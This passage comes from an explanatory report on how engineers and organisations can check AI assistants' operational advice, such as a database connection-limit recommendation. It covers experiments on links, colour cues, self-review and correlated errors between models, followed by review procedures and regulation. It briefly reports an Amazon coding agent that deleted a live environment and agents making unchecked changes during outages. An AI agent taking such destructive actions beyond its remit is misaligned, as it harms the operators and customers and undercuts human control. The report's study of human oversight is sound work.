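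In a second experiment, 120 people all used a language model. One group saw no colours, one saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the hard comparison, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with both. People who saw colours took longer and averaged 3.0 or 3.6 searches, depending on the group, compared with 2.2 for those who didn't. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was about the same with or without colours, so the colours don't seem to have discouraged people from accepting right answers.

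The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the hard comparison. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and a second search could correct them. Even so, more than four in ten people chose wrongly. The highlights in the trial by Bo and colleagues helped less, perhaps because they fell on words in an argument, where there was often no fact to look up.

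Spatharioti and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vasconcelos and others on highlighting in AI-written code. Marking the parts that a programmer was likely to edit worked better than marking the parts to which the model had given a low probability, so a low probability may not be the best sign of an error in code.

### Steps that force thought

Some designs interrupt people before they can accept an answer, by holding back information or making them commit to an answer before they see the advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes someone stop and reconsider a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such designs reduced unthinking acceptance more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But *An Experimental Comparison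 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Showing people part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

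The effort of checking may matter more than the interruption. In five studies with 731 people, also described in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A general explanation of connection pools would probably not make checking that easy, but "4 × 200 = 800, and the database accepts 300" would.

### Links to sources

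Links can help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 people on obscure factual questions with two possible answers. An assistant's reply was either right or wrong, and came with or without three links. When the reply gave an answer without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Links added about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because some people found a contradiction and took time to resolve it.

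An explanation without links raised agreement with right answers to 78.2% and with wrong answers to 82.8%. Links were clearly better, but people who had them still accepted over two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had also reviewed the sources and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an engineer can't count on.

People opened a link in about 28% of the tasks that offered bare answers with links. In everyday use, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that 42.1% of participants who saw citations in an experiment checked at least one, but that figure covers a whole session, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

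Opening a cited link may reveal that it is irrelevant. In the same experiment, people who checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even though they spent more time on answers with references.

The quality of the sources varies between assistants. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references that nine assistants gave in July 2025. Average accuracy ranged from 2.27 to 3.25 on a four-point scale. They rated the sources themselves, and an accurate page may not support the claim that cites it. A page can also support the claim but be out of date, as in Amazon's wiki incident. For a decision about connection limits, a link to the database's current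 settings is therefore more useful than a link to a general guide.

### Asking the assistant to check itself

An assistant is best at reviewing its own answer when it has explicit conditions to check the answer against. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check. On this task, reconsidering removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

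The models gained much less on expert-level exam questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 11% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5%, so its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13.5%. Asking "Are you sure?" about a recommendation is more like the exam, but an engineer can make the task more like the puzzle by asking the assistant to check the new pool limit against the database's cap.

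*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models also correct errors in other people's text more readily than the same errors in their own, which is another reason to try a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The model found 27% of the errors in a new session, 28% in the original session and 23% in a second review in the original session. These differences deserve little weight because Song excluded one set of results whose records could not be verified, and the others lack the model's raw output. The model missed more than 70% of the errors in all three conditions.

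An engineer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. Agreement was more useful with a smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy rose from 58% overall to 72% at the same level of agreement. These are old models, but a smaller check on three newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, also found that they often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

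Disagreement between two answers is more informative than agreement. As described earlier, GPT-5 gave far fewer wrong answers when it declined every question on which its two answers disagreed. An engineer who gets two different recommendations for the same fault has good reason to check further, but getting the same one twice is weak evidence that it is right.

### Asking a second model

A second model helps people catch wrong advice to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

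Two things therefore make agreement less convincing: models tend to fail on the same questions, and they tend to fail in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent.

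Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, or 40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%, or 104. The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they pick the same option a third of the time if their errors are independent and 60% of the time if their errors are correlated.

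| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 704 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 62 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 42 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 192 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | **2%** | **8%** |

Agreement between the two models still makes an answer more likely to be right, because 8% of agreed answers are wrong, compared with 20% of answers from either model alone. But an engineer who treats the models as independent will expect only 2% of agreed answers to be wrong.

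A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The votes of k models with an average correlation of r are equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, or 2.2 for these nine. When all nine agreed, their verdict matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation can be higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A colleague may therefore be a more independent adviser than another model.

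Taking a vote among several models doesn't reliably catch wrong answers. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it out. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of one set of maths problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers.

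Choosing a second model from another company helps less than people might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, using the models' internal calculations to determine their verdicts. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the two models were.

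The information the models receive may matter even more. Two models that aren't given the database's cap may produce the same bad advice, so an engineer will probably learn more by giving the second model the database's settings than by asking it the same incomplete question.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The engineer asks the model separately whether the new limit fits under the cap and whether it exceeds the cap. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. Two wrong answers can still be consistent with each other, so the check can expose an error but can't rule one out.

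### Engineers and deadlines

Links have the best evidence of improving people's judgement, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Colour coding also helped when it marked a wrong figure that people could look up. A general warning may have helped on one task. Withheld answers and highlighted words mainly made people less trusting, while explanations mainly made them more trusting.

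Very little of this evidence comes from engineers. The code-highlighting study by Vasconcelos and others involved programming, and Song's review test used code and technical documents but measured only what the model found. Most of the other experiments tested members of the public with no deadline. The exception is deciding before seeing the advice, which Swaroop and colleagues tested with a timer in their alien-medicine puzzles.

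The figures for links suggest, as a rough estimate, that they could be worth the time they take in an outage. In the earlier example, each minute of delay costs $2,000 and a wrong change costs $240,000. If 15% of recommendations are wrong, links would add about 14 seconds on average, costing about $470. If they stopped engineers from following one wrong recommendation in ten, they would prevent an average loss of 0.15 × 0.1 × $240,000 = $3,600 per recommendation. Reading a log takes longer than checking a fact about Brazil's population, but links would still save money if they added a full minute.

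Running a second model need not add any delay, because it can work while the engineer reads the first answer. In the example with shared errors, it would disagree with the first model on 138 of that model's 200 wrong answers and 96 of its 800 right ones. When the models disagreed, the engineer would have to spend time finding out which was right.

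## How should an organisation check a recommendation before acting?

An organisation should check a recommendation more carefully when a mistake could do more damage or would be harder to undo. Most recommendations need only a quick trial. For a serious one, an engineer should write down the evidence and assumptions behind the advice, confirm on the live system the facts that the decision depends on, try the change on a small scale and have a named person decide whether to proceed. No one seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. Some steps are based on the experiments described earlier, and others on long-standing engineering practice.

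### Sorting decisions by how hard they are to undo

The time it takes to reverse a change is only part of what a mistake costs. A rough estimate is

loss = c × (minutes to notice + minutes to undo) + whatever undoing can't restore

where c is the cost per minute while the mistake is live. An engineer can reset a connection limit in a minute. But if nobody notices the harm for 20 minutes, and each minute costs $2,000, the mistake costs $42,000 plus any lasting damage.

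| Recommendation | Time to notice and undo a mistake | What undoing can't restore | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more detail in a test server's log | Minutes | Nothing | None, just try it |
| Raise a live service's connection limit | About 20 minutes | Customers who gave up | Record, small trial, named decider |
| Delete old customer records | Days, if the backup works | Anything missing from the backup | The same, after a practice restore |
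| Choose a database for a new service | Months | The engineers' time | Record, prototype, named decider |

The consequences of a change should determine how carefully it is checked, more than its type, since raising a connection limit is harmless on a test database and serious on a live one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts changes partly by type in its guidance for teams that modify AI agents. Minor edits to an agent's instructions need only automated validation. New tool integrations also need peer review, and giving the agent more autonomy needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. These categories are quick to apply, but someone has to know which edits are minor. AWS limits the lowest tier to edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, yet in the tests by Vardi and Sedoc, repeating and rewording a question reversed some models'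 recommendations.

Until someone has tested the method for undoing a change, the organisation is only assuming that it works. Before deleting records, for example, an engineer should restore the backup to a spare machine and confirm that the records are there.

### A record for serious decisions

The record has five entries and should fit on half a page:

- **Claim:** what the change will achieve and by when, in numbers if possible.
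- **Evidence:** readings, logs or settings from this system, with links.
- **Assumptions:** what has to be true for the change to work but nobody has confirmed.
- **What would show it wrong:** a result that would make the engineer stop or reverse the change.
- **Reversal:** the steps, how long they take and who can carry them out.

Before acting on a recommendation, an engineer can write down what result would show that it was wrong. This helps identify recommendations that are too vague to test, such as "This should improve stability", which is compatible with almost any outcome. An engineer can check a specific prediction, such as "Waits for a connection will fall below 10 milliseconds within two minutes", two minutes after making the change.

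An assistant can draft the record, but the draft may just restate the recommendation in a new format. Like a longer explanation, a neatly completed form could make people more confident without helping them spot errors. The engineer should therefore personally take at least the reading on which the recommendation depends. The change-one-fact test helps to identify that reading. If a different value would reverse the advice, that value belongs under "Evidence".

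### Sources with owners

In Amazon's wiki incident, the advice came from an out-of-date source. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance but does not describe the new version. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, an article about the incident by Jon Iwry, recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. Someone has to keep those sources current, so each page that engineers rely on for serious changes should show its owner and last review date.

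Checking the value on the running system is better still. The configuration file may not match it, because PostgreSQL applies a new connection limit only when the server starts. If an administrator changed the file from 300 to 500 last week and nobody has restarted the server, the limit is still 300. Documentation is also needed for what the running system can't show, such as why the team chose 300 or which other programs will need connections next month.

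If a company has 400 wiki pages and their owners review each one for ten minutes twice a year, the reviews take about 133 hours a year. Reviewing only the 40 pages that bear on serious changes takes about 13 hours. Each page's owner should be a team or a role, since individuals leave. The assistant's search tool can flag pages that are overdue for review instead of hiding them, because many old pages are still correct.

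### A small trial

Operations teams commonly use a staged release, in which they apply a change to a small part of the system, watch it, and then extend it to the rest. This limits the damage from a mistake and can settle a question that more discussion can't. Arguing with the assistant is a poor alternative because pushing back can make its stated confidence less accurate.

A busy service produces evidence quickly. Suppose a change makes one request in 1,000 fail and failures are otherwise very rare. After 3,000 requests, the chance of having seen at least one failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If four instances share 1,000 requests a second equally, one instance handles 3,000 in 12 seconds. However, a fault that occurs only at the daily peak won't appear until then.

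A staged release protects the rest of the system only if the parts don't share the resource at risk. In the connection-pool example, the database accepts 300 connections, and each of the four instances may open 50. If the engineer tries the limit of 200 on one instance, the total can reach 200 + 3 × 50 = 350. The database could then refuse connections from all four instances and every other program that uses it. A limit of 140 would pass the trial, since 140 + 150 = 290, but fail in the full release, since 4 × 140 = 560. Before starting, the engineer should work out which resources the trial shares with the rest of the system and how much of each the full release could use.

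Some changes can't be made in stages, but they can still be tested first. Before a deletion, an engineer can run the command in a mode that only lists what it would delete, or try it on a copy. When choosing a database, a team may learn more from two days of prototyping the hardest query than from a week of comparing features.

### A named decider

An organisation should name the person who decides whether to act on a recommendation, so that someone is responsible for refusing bad advice. At Meta, the engineer who consulted the AI agent had no chance to hold back its answer, and a colleague acted on it. The named person needs the authority to say no and enough knowledge to judge the evidence. When a change affects something shared, such as a database's connection limit, whoever is responsible for the shared part should decide.

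The person deciding should look at the symptoms and readings and write down a tentative answer before opening the recommendation. Answering first was associated with less over-reliance in the timed alien-medicine puzzles. Those puzzles were far simpler than a database fault, but writing one line before reading the advice takes very little time.

### The connection limit as a planned change

Suppose the service handles 1,000 requests a second, and the company expects 5,000 a second during a sale in two weeks. Each request holds a connection for 0.05 seconds, so the service will need an average of 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 connections. Its four instances can open only 200 in total, so it will run short. The assistant recommends raising the connection limit to 200 per instance.

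The engineer treats this as a serious decision because a mistake would affect every program on the database during the sale. The "Evidence" entry is enough to reject the advice, because the live database accepts 300 connections and four instances with 200 each could open 800. But with two weeks to go, the company can also raise the cap. The database's owner proposes raising it to 500 and limiting each instance to 100, which allows the service 400 connections and leaves 100 for other programs.

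| Entry | Record for the revised plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 5,000 requests a second, requests will wait less than 10 milliseconds for a connection |
| Evidence | Current cap, read from the live database today; 0.05 seconds per request, from last month's monitoring; the sales team's traffic forecast |
| Assumptions | The database won't slow down with this many queries at once; other programs need fewer than 100 connections |
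| What would show it wrong | An average above 0.06 seconds per request in a load test |
| Reversal | Return the limits to 50 per instance, then lower the cap at the next restart |

The 0.06-second figure comes from the same arithmetic. At 0.06 seconds, the service needs 300 of its 400 connections, which leaves a quarter free for short peaks. At 0.08 seconds, it needs all 400, and requests will start to queue. The order of the reversal also matters, because lowering the cap first would leave the instances able to open 400 connections when the database accepts only 300.

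The main assumption is about the combined load, which a trial on one live instance can't test, so the engineer sends artificial traffic at 5,000 requests a second to a copy of the whole system. If the average stays below 0.06 seconds, the database's owner approves the plan, and an administrator restarts the database at a quiet hour. The engineer then raises the limit on one instance, to catch simple mistakes such as a mistyped setting, and raises it on the others the next day.

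### The same advice with five minutes available

Now suppose the service is already timing out after a release, each minute costs $2,000, and the assistant says that a limit of 200 "will resolve the timeouts". The person leading the response allows five minutes for checks, which could cost up to $10,000.

1. In the first minute, the lead takes responsibility for the decision and stops any AI agent from making further changes. An engineer reads the cap from the live database, finds that 800 exceeds 300 and rejects the advice.
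2. In the next two minutes, the engineer looks for recent changes and opens the slow-query log, which shows a 4-second query that first appeared with the latest release.
3. In the fourth minute, the engineer confirms that the release made no change to the database that would prevent a rollback. The engineer then posts one line in the incident chat, giving the planned action, the expected result and the way to undo it.
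4. In the fifth minute, the engineer starts rolling back one instance and compares it with the other three.

The restored instance handles 250 requests a second and needs 250 × 0.05 = 12.5 of its 50 connections. Even if the struggling database takes twice as long per request, the instance needs only 25, so its waits should almost disappear while the other instances still have waits of over 20 seconds. If that happens, the engineer rolls back the other instances. If the five minutes had produced no diagnosis, the lead's best choice would have been an action that was easy to reverse, such as switching off a non-essential feature.

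Hochstein gives a good reason to stop the agents early. If they have tried and failed to repair a fault, people have to understand the fault and the effects of those attempts together, possibly while the agents are still making changes. The lead should also ask for a list of everything the agents have changed.

| Check | Planned change | Outage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the new limit with the cap | Yes | Yes | Automate the comparison |
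| Written record | Half a page | One line | Complete the other entries |
| Source | Live reading and named owners | Live reading only | Find out why the assistant lacked the cap |
| Trial | Load test, then one instance | One instance | Confirm the recovery at the next peak |
| Decision | Database's owner | Incident lead | Judge it on what the lead knew then |

The later review should check whether the service recovered for the expected reason, since falling traffic can make a useless change look successful. It should also cover bad advice that someone rejected, because the next engineer to receive it might not check it. Similarly, Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not customers noticed them.

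### Finding out whether the checks work

An organisation can start by logging each serious recommendation, the assistant's stated confidence, the decision, the outcome and the minutes spent checking. After a hundred or so entries, the organisation may be able to see how often the assistant was right about its systems when it said "definitely".

The log does not show whether rejected advice would have worked. To find out, engineers can try a random sample of rejected recommendations on a copy of the system. They can also run exercises with recommendations that the organisers know to be right or wrong. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The wrong recommendations should resemble real ones, for example by relying on an outdated page or omitting a cap. The organisers must prevent anyone from applying the wrong ones to a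 live system.

An exercise needs right recommendations as well, or a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose two teams each receive 20 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones:

| Team | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| B | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If 15 of every 100 real recommendations are wrong, team B will catch three more errors per 100 than team A. At $240,000 per error, this saves $720,000. But team B will also reject 42.5 more correct recommendations. If each of those rejections prolongs an outage by 30 minutes, at a cost of $60,000, together they cost $2.55 million. Team B does better only if rejecting a correct recommendation costs less than about $17,000, or eight and a half minutes of outage. For planned changes, where a rejection may only mean another day's work, team B could well do better.

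A small exercise gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a team's checks catch. A team that catches 14 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. People also look harder when they know they are in an exercise, so the results probably overstate how well the checks work in practice. Counts of real incidents are even harder to interpret. If a company has two incidents in one quarter and one in the next, chance could easily explain the fall.

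Two reviewers who check the same recommendations separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15 in total. The pair found 14 between them, so they both missed about one. The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

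### What companies have published

Since 2025, companies have published some of their rules but almost nothing about how well they work. After its coding agent deleted a live environment in December 2025, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before granting permission to change live systems. This would make it harder for one person to give an agent too much power, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an engineer who already has access from following bad advice.

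The evidence about Amazon's retail business is less clear. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the briefing note for Amazon's March 2026 meeting listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", as a contributing factor. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the two-reviewer rule and other "controlled friction" as temporary measures while the company strengthened its longer-term safeguards. Wharton states as fact that Amazon added senior review of AI-assisted changes, and recommends the practice to other companies. But Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, so its experience can't show that such reviews work.

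Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many errors the reset caught, how much good work it delayed or whether outages fell. A fall in outages would be weak evidence, because Amazon started the reset after an unusually bad period and a calmer one would probably have followed anyway. Extra reviews can also reduce outages simply by reducing the number of changes. If a company goes from 10 outages in 10,000 changes to 5 in 5,000, its outages halve, but each change is as risky as before. A better test would compare outages per 1,000 changes on the systems in the reset with the rate on similar systems outside it.

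### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

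These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the duties will probably not apply to most engineering advice. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, AI used to run critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm to people or property, and its user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud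 computing centre would be high-risk. The draft excludes systems that are merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", such as AI that manages trouble tickets or AI that helps technicians use a network-maintenance guide.

Under this draft, an assistant that recommends a connection limit would not be high-risk, even if bad advice could take a large shop offline. An assistant used by an engineer at a water company may be closer to qualifying, since the draft classifies a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. AI built into a regulated product, such as rail equipment, can also qualify by a separate route. A company can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output. The final guidelines may differ from the draft.

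Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with exceptions for policing and border control. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For an engineer, the context includes the employer's deadlines.

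Under "Govern 3.2" of its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have policies that define who does what when people work with AI and oversee it. This is broad enough to cover engineering advice. But NIST's supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), describes the framework as voluntary.

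The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in operations. The framework covers risk tiers, human control, testing and independent challenge. A bank whose engineers act on AI advice about payment systems may therefore have to explain to an examiner how it checks that advice, although no general law requires other companies to have such checks.

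### Routine approvals, queues and shortcuts

Approvals can become a habit, especially when an assistant is usually right and most suspicions turn out to be false alarms. A form that requires the approver to enter the database's current cap is harder to complete without thinking than one with only an "Approve" button. An organisation can also test whether approvers still notice errors by including recommendations it knows are wrong in exercises. There is little evidence yet that either measure keeps engineers alert over months of use.

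Senior reviewers can also become a bottleneck, and the delay grows much faster than the workload. Suppose one reviewer gets 20 requests a day, each takes 20 minutes on average, and the working day is seven hours. The reviewer is busy 95% of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

20 × 0.952 / (1 − 0.952) ≈ 400 minutes

which is almost a full working day. If better sorting halves the number of requests, the average wait falls to about 18 minutes. Concentration may be scarce as well. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers in which time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. Peers can check most readings and calculations, leaving senior engineers to judge the assumptions.

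When checks are slow, people find ways around them, such as labelling ordinary changes as emergencies. An organisation can watch for this by tracking the share of changes that use the short procedure. If that share rises from 5% to 30% without an increase in outages, the full procedure is probably too slow, and punishing engineers for avoiding it won't solve that problem.

Delay can also be dangerous in planned work. A security update that waits a week for approval leaves the system exposed for that week. The record for such a change should include the expected harm from waiting, so that whoever decides compares two risks instead of assuming that waiting is safe. For outages, the earlier calculation of the harm caused by delaying for a check sometimes favours acting first, particularly when the change is easy to undo.

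Automating the check overcomes several of these objections for errors that someone has foreseen. After the connection-pool outage, the company could have its release software reject any change in which the number of instances times the pool limit exceeds the database's cap, minus a reserve for other programs. The check takes seconds and works the same way at three in the morning, whether the idea came from an assistant or a colleague. AWS recommends running automated validation before any human approval, which also saves reviewers from reading changes that would fail. An automatic rule can't catch a mistake that nobody has thought of. Someone must also be responsible for updating it, because a rule still set to a cap of 300 will block good changes after the cap rises to 500.
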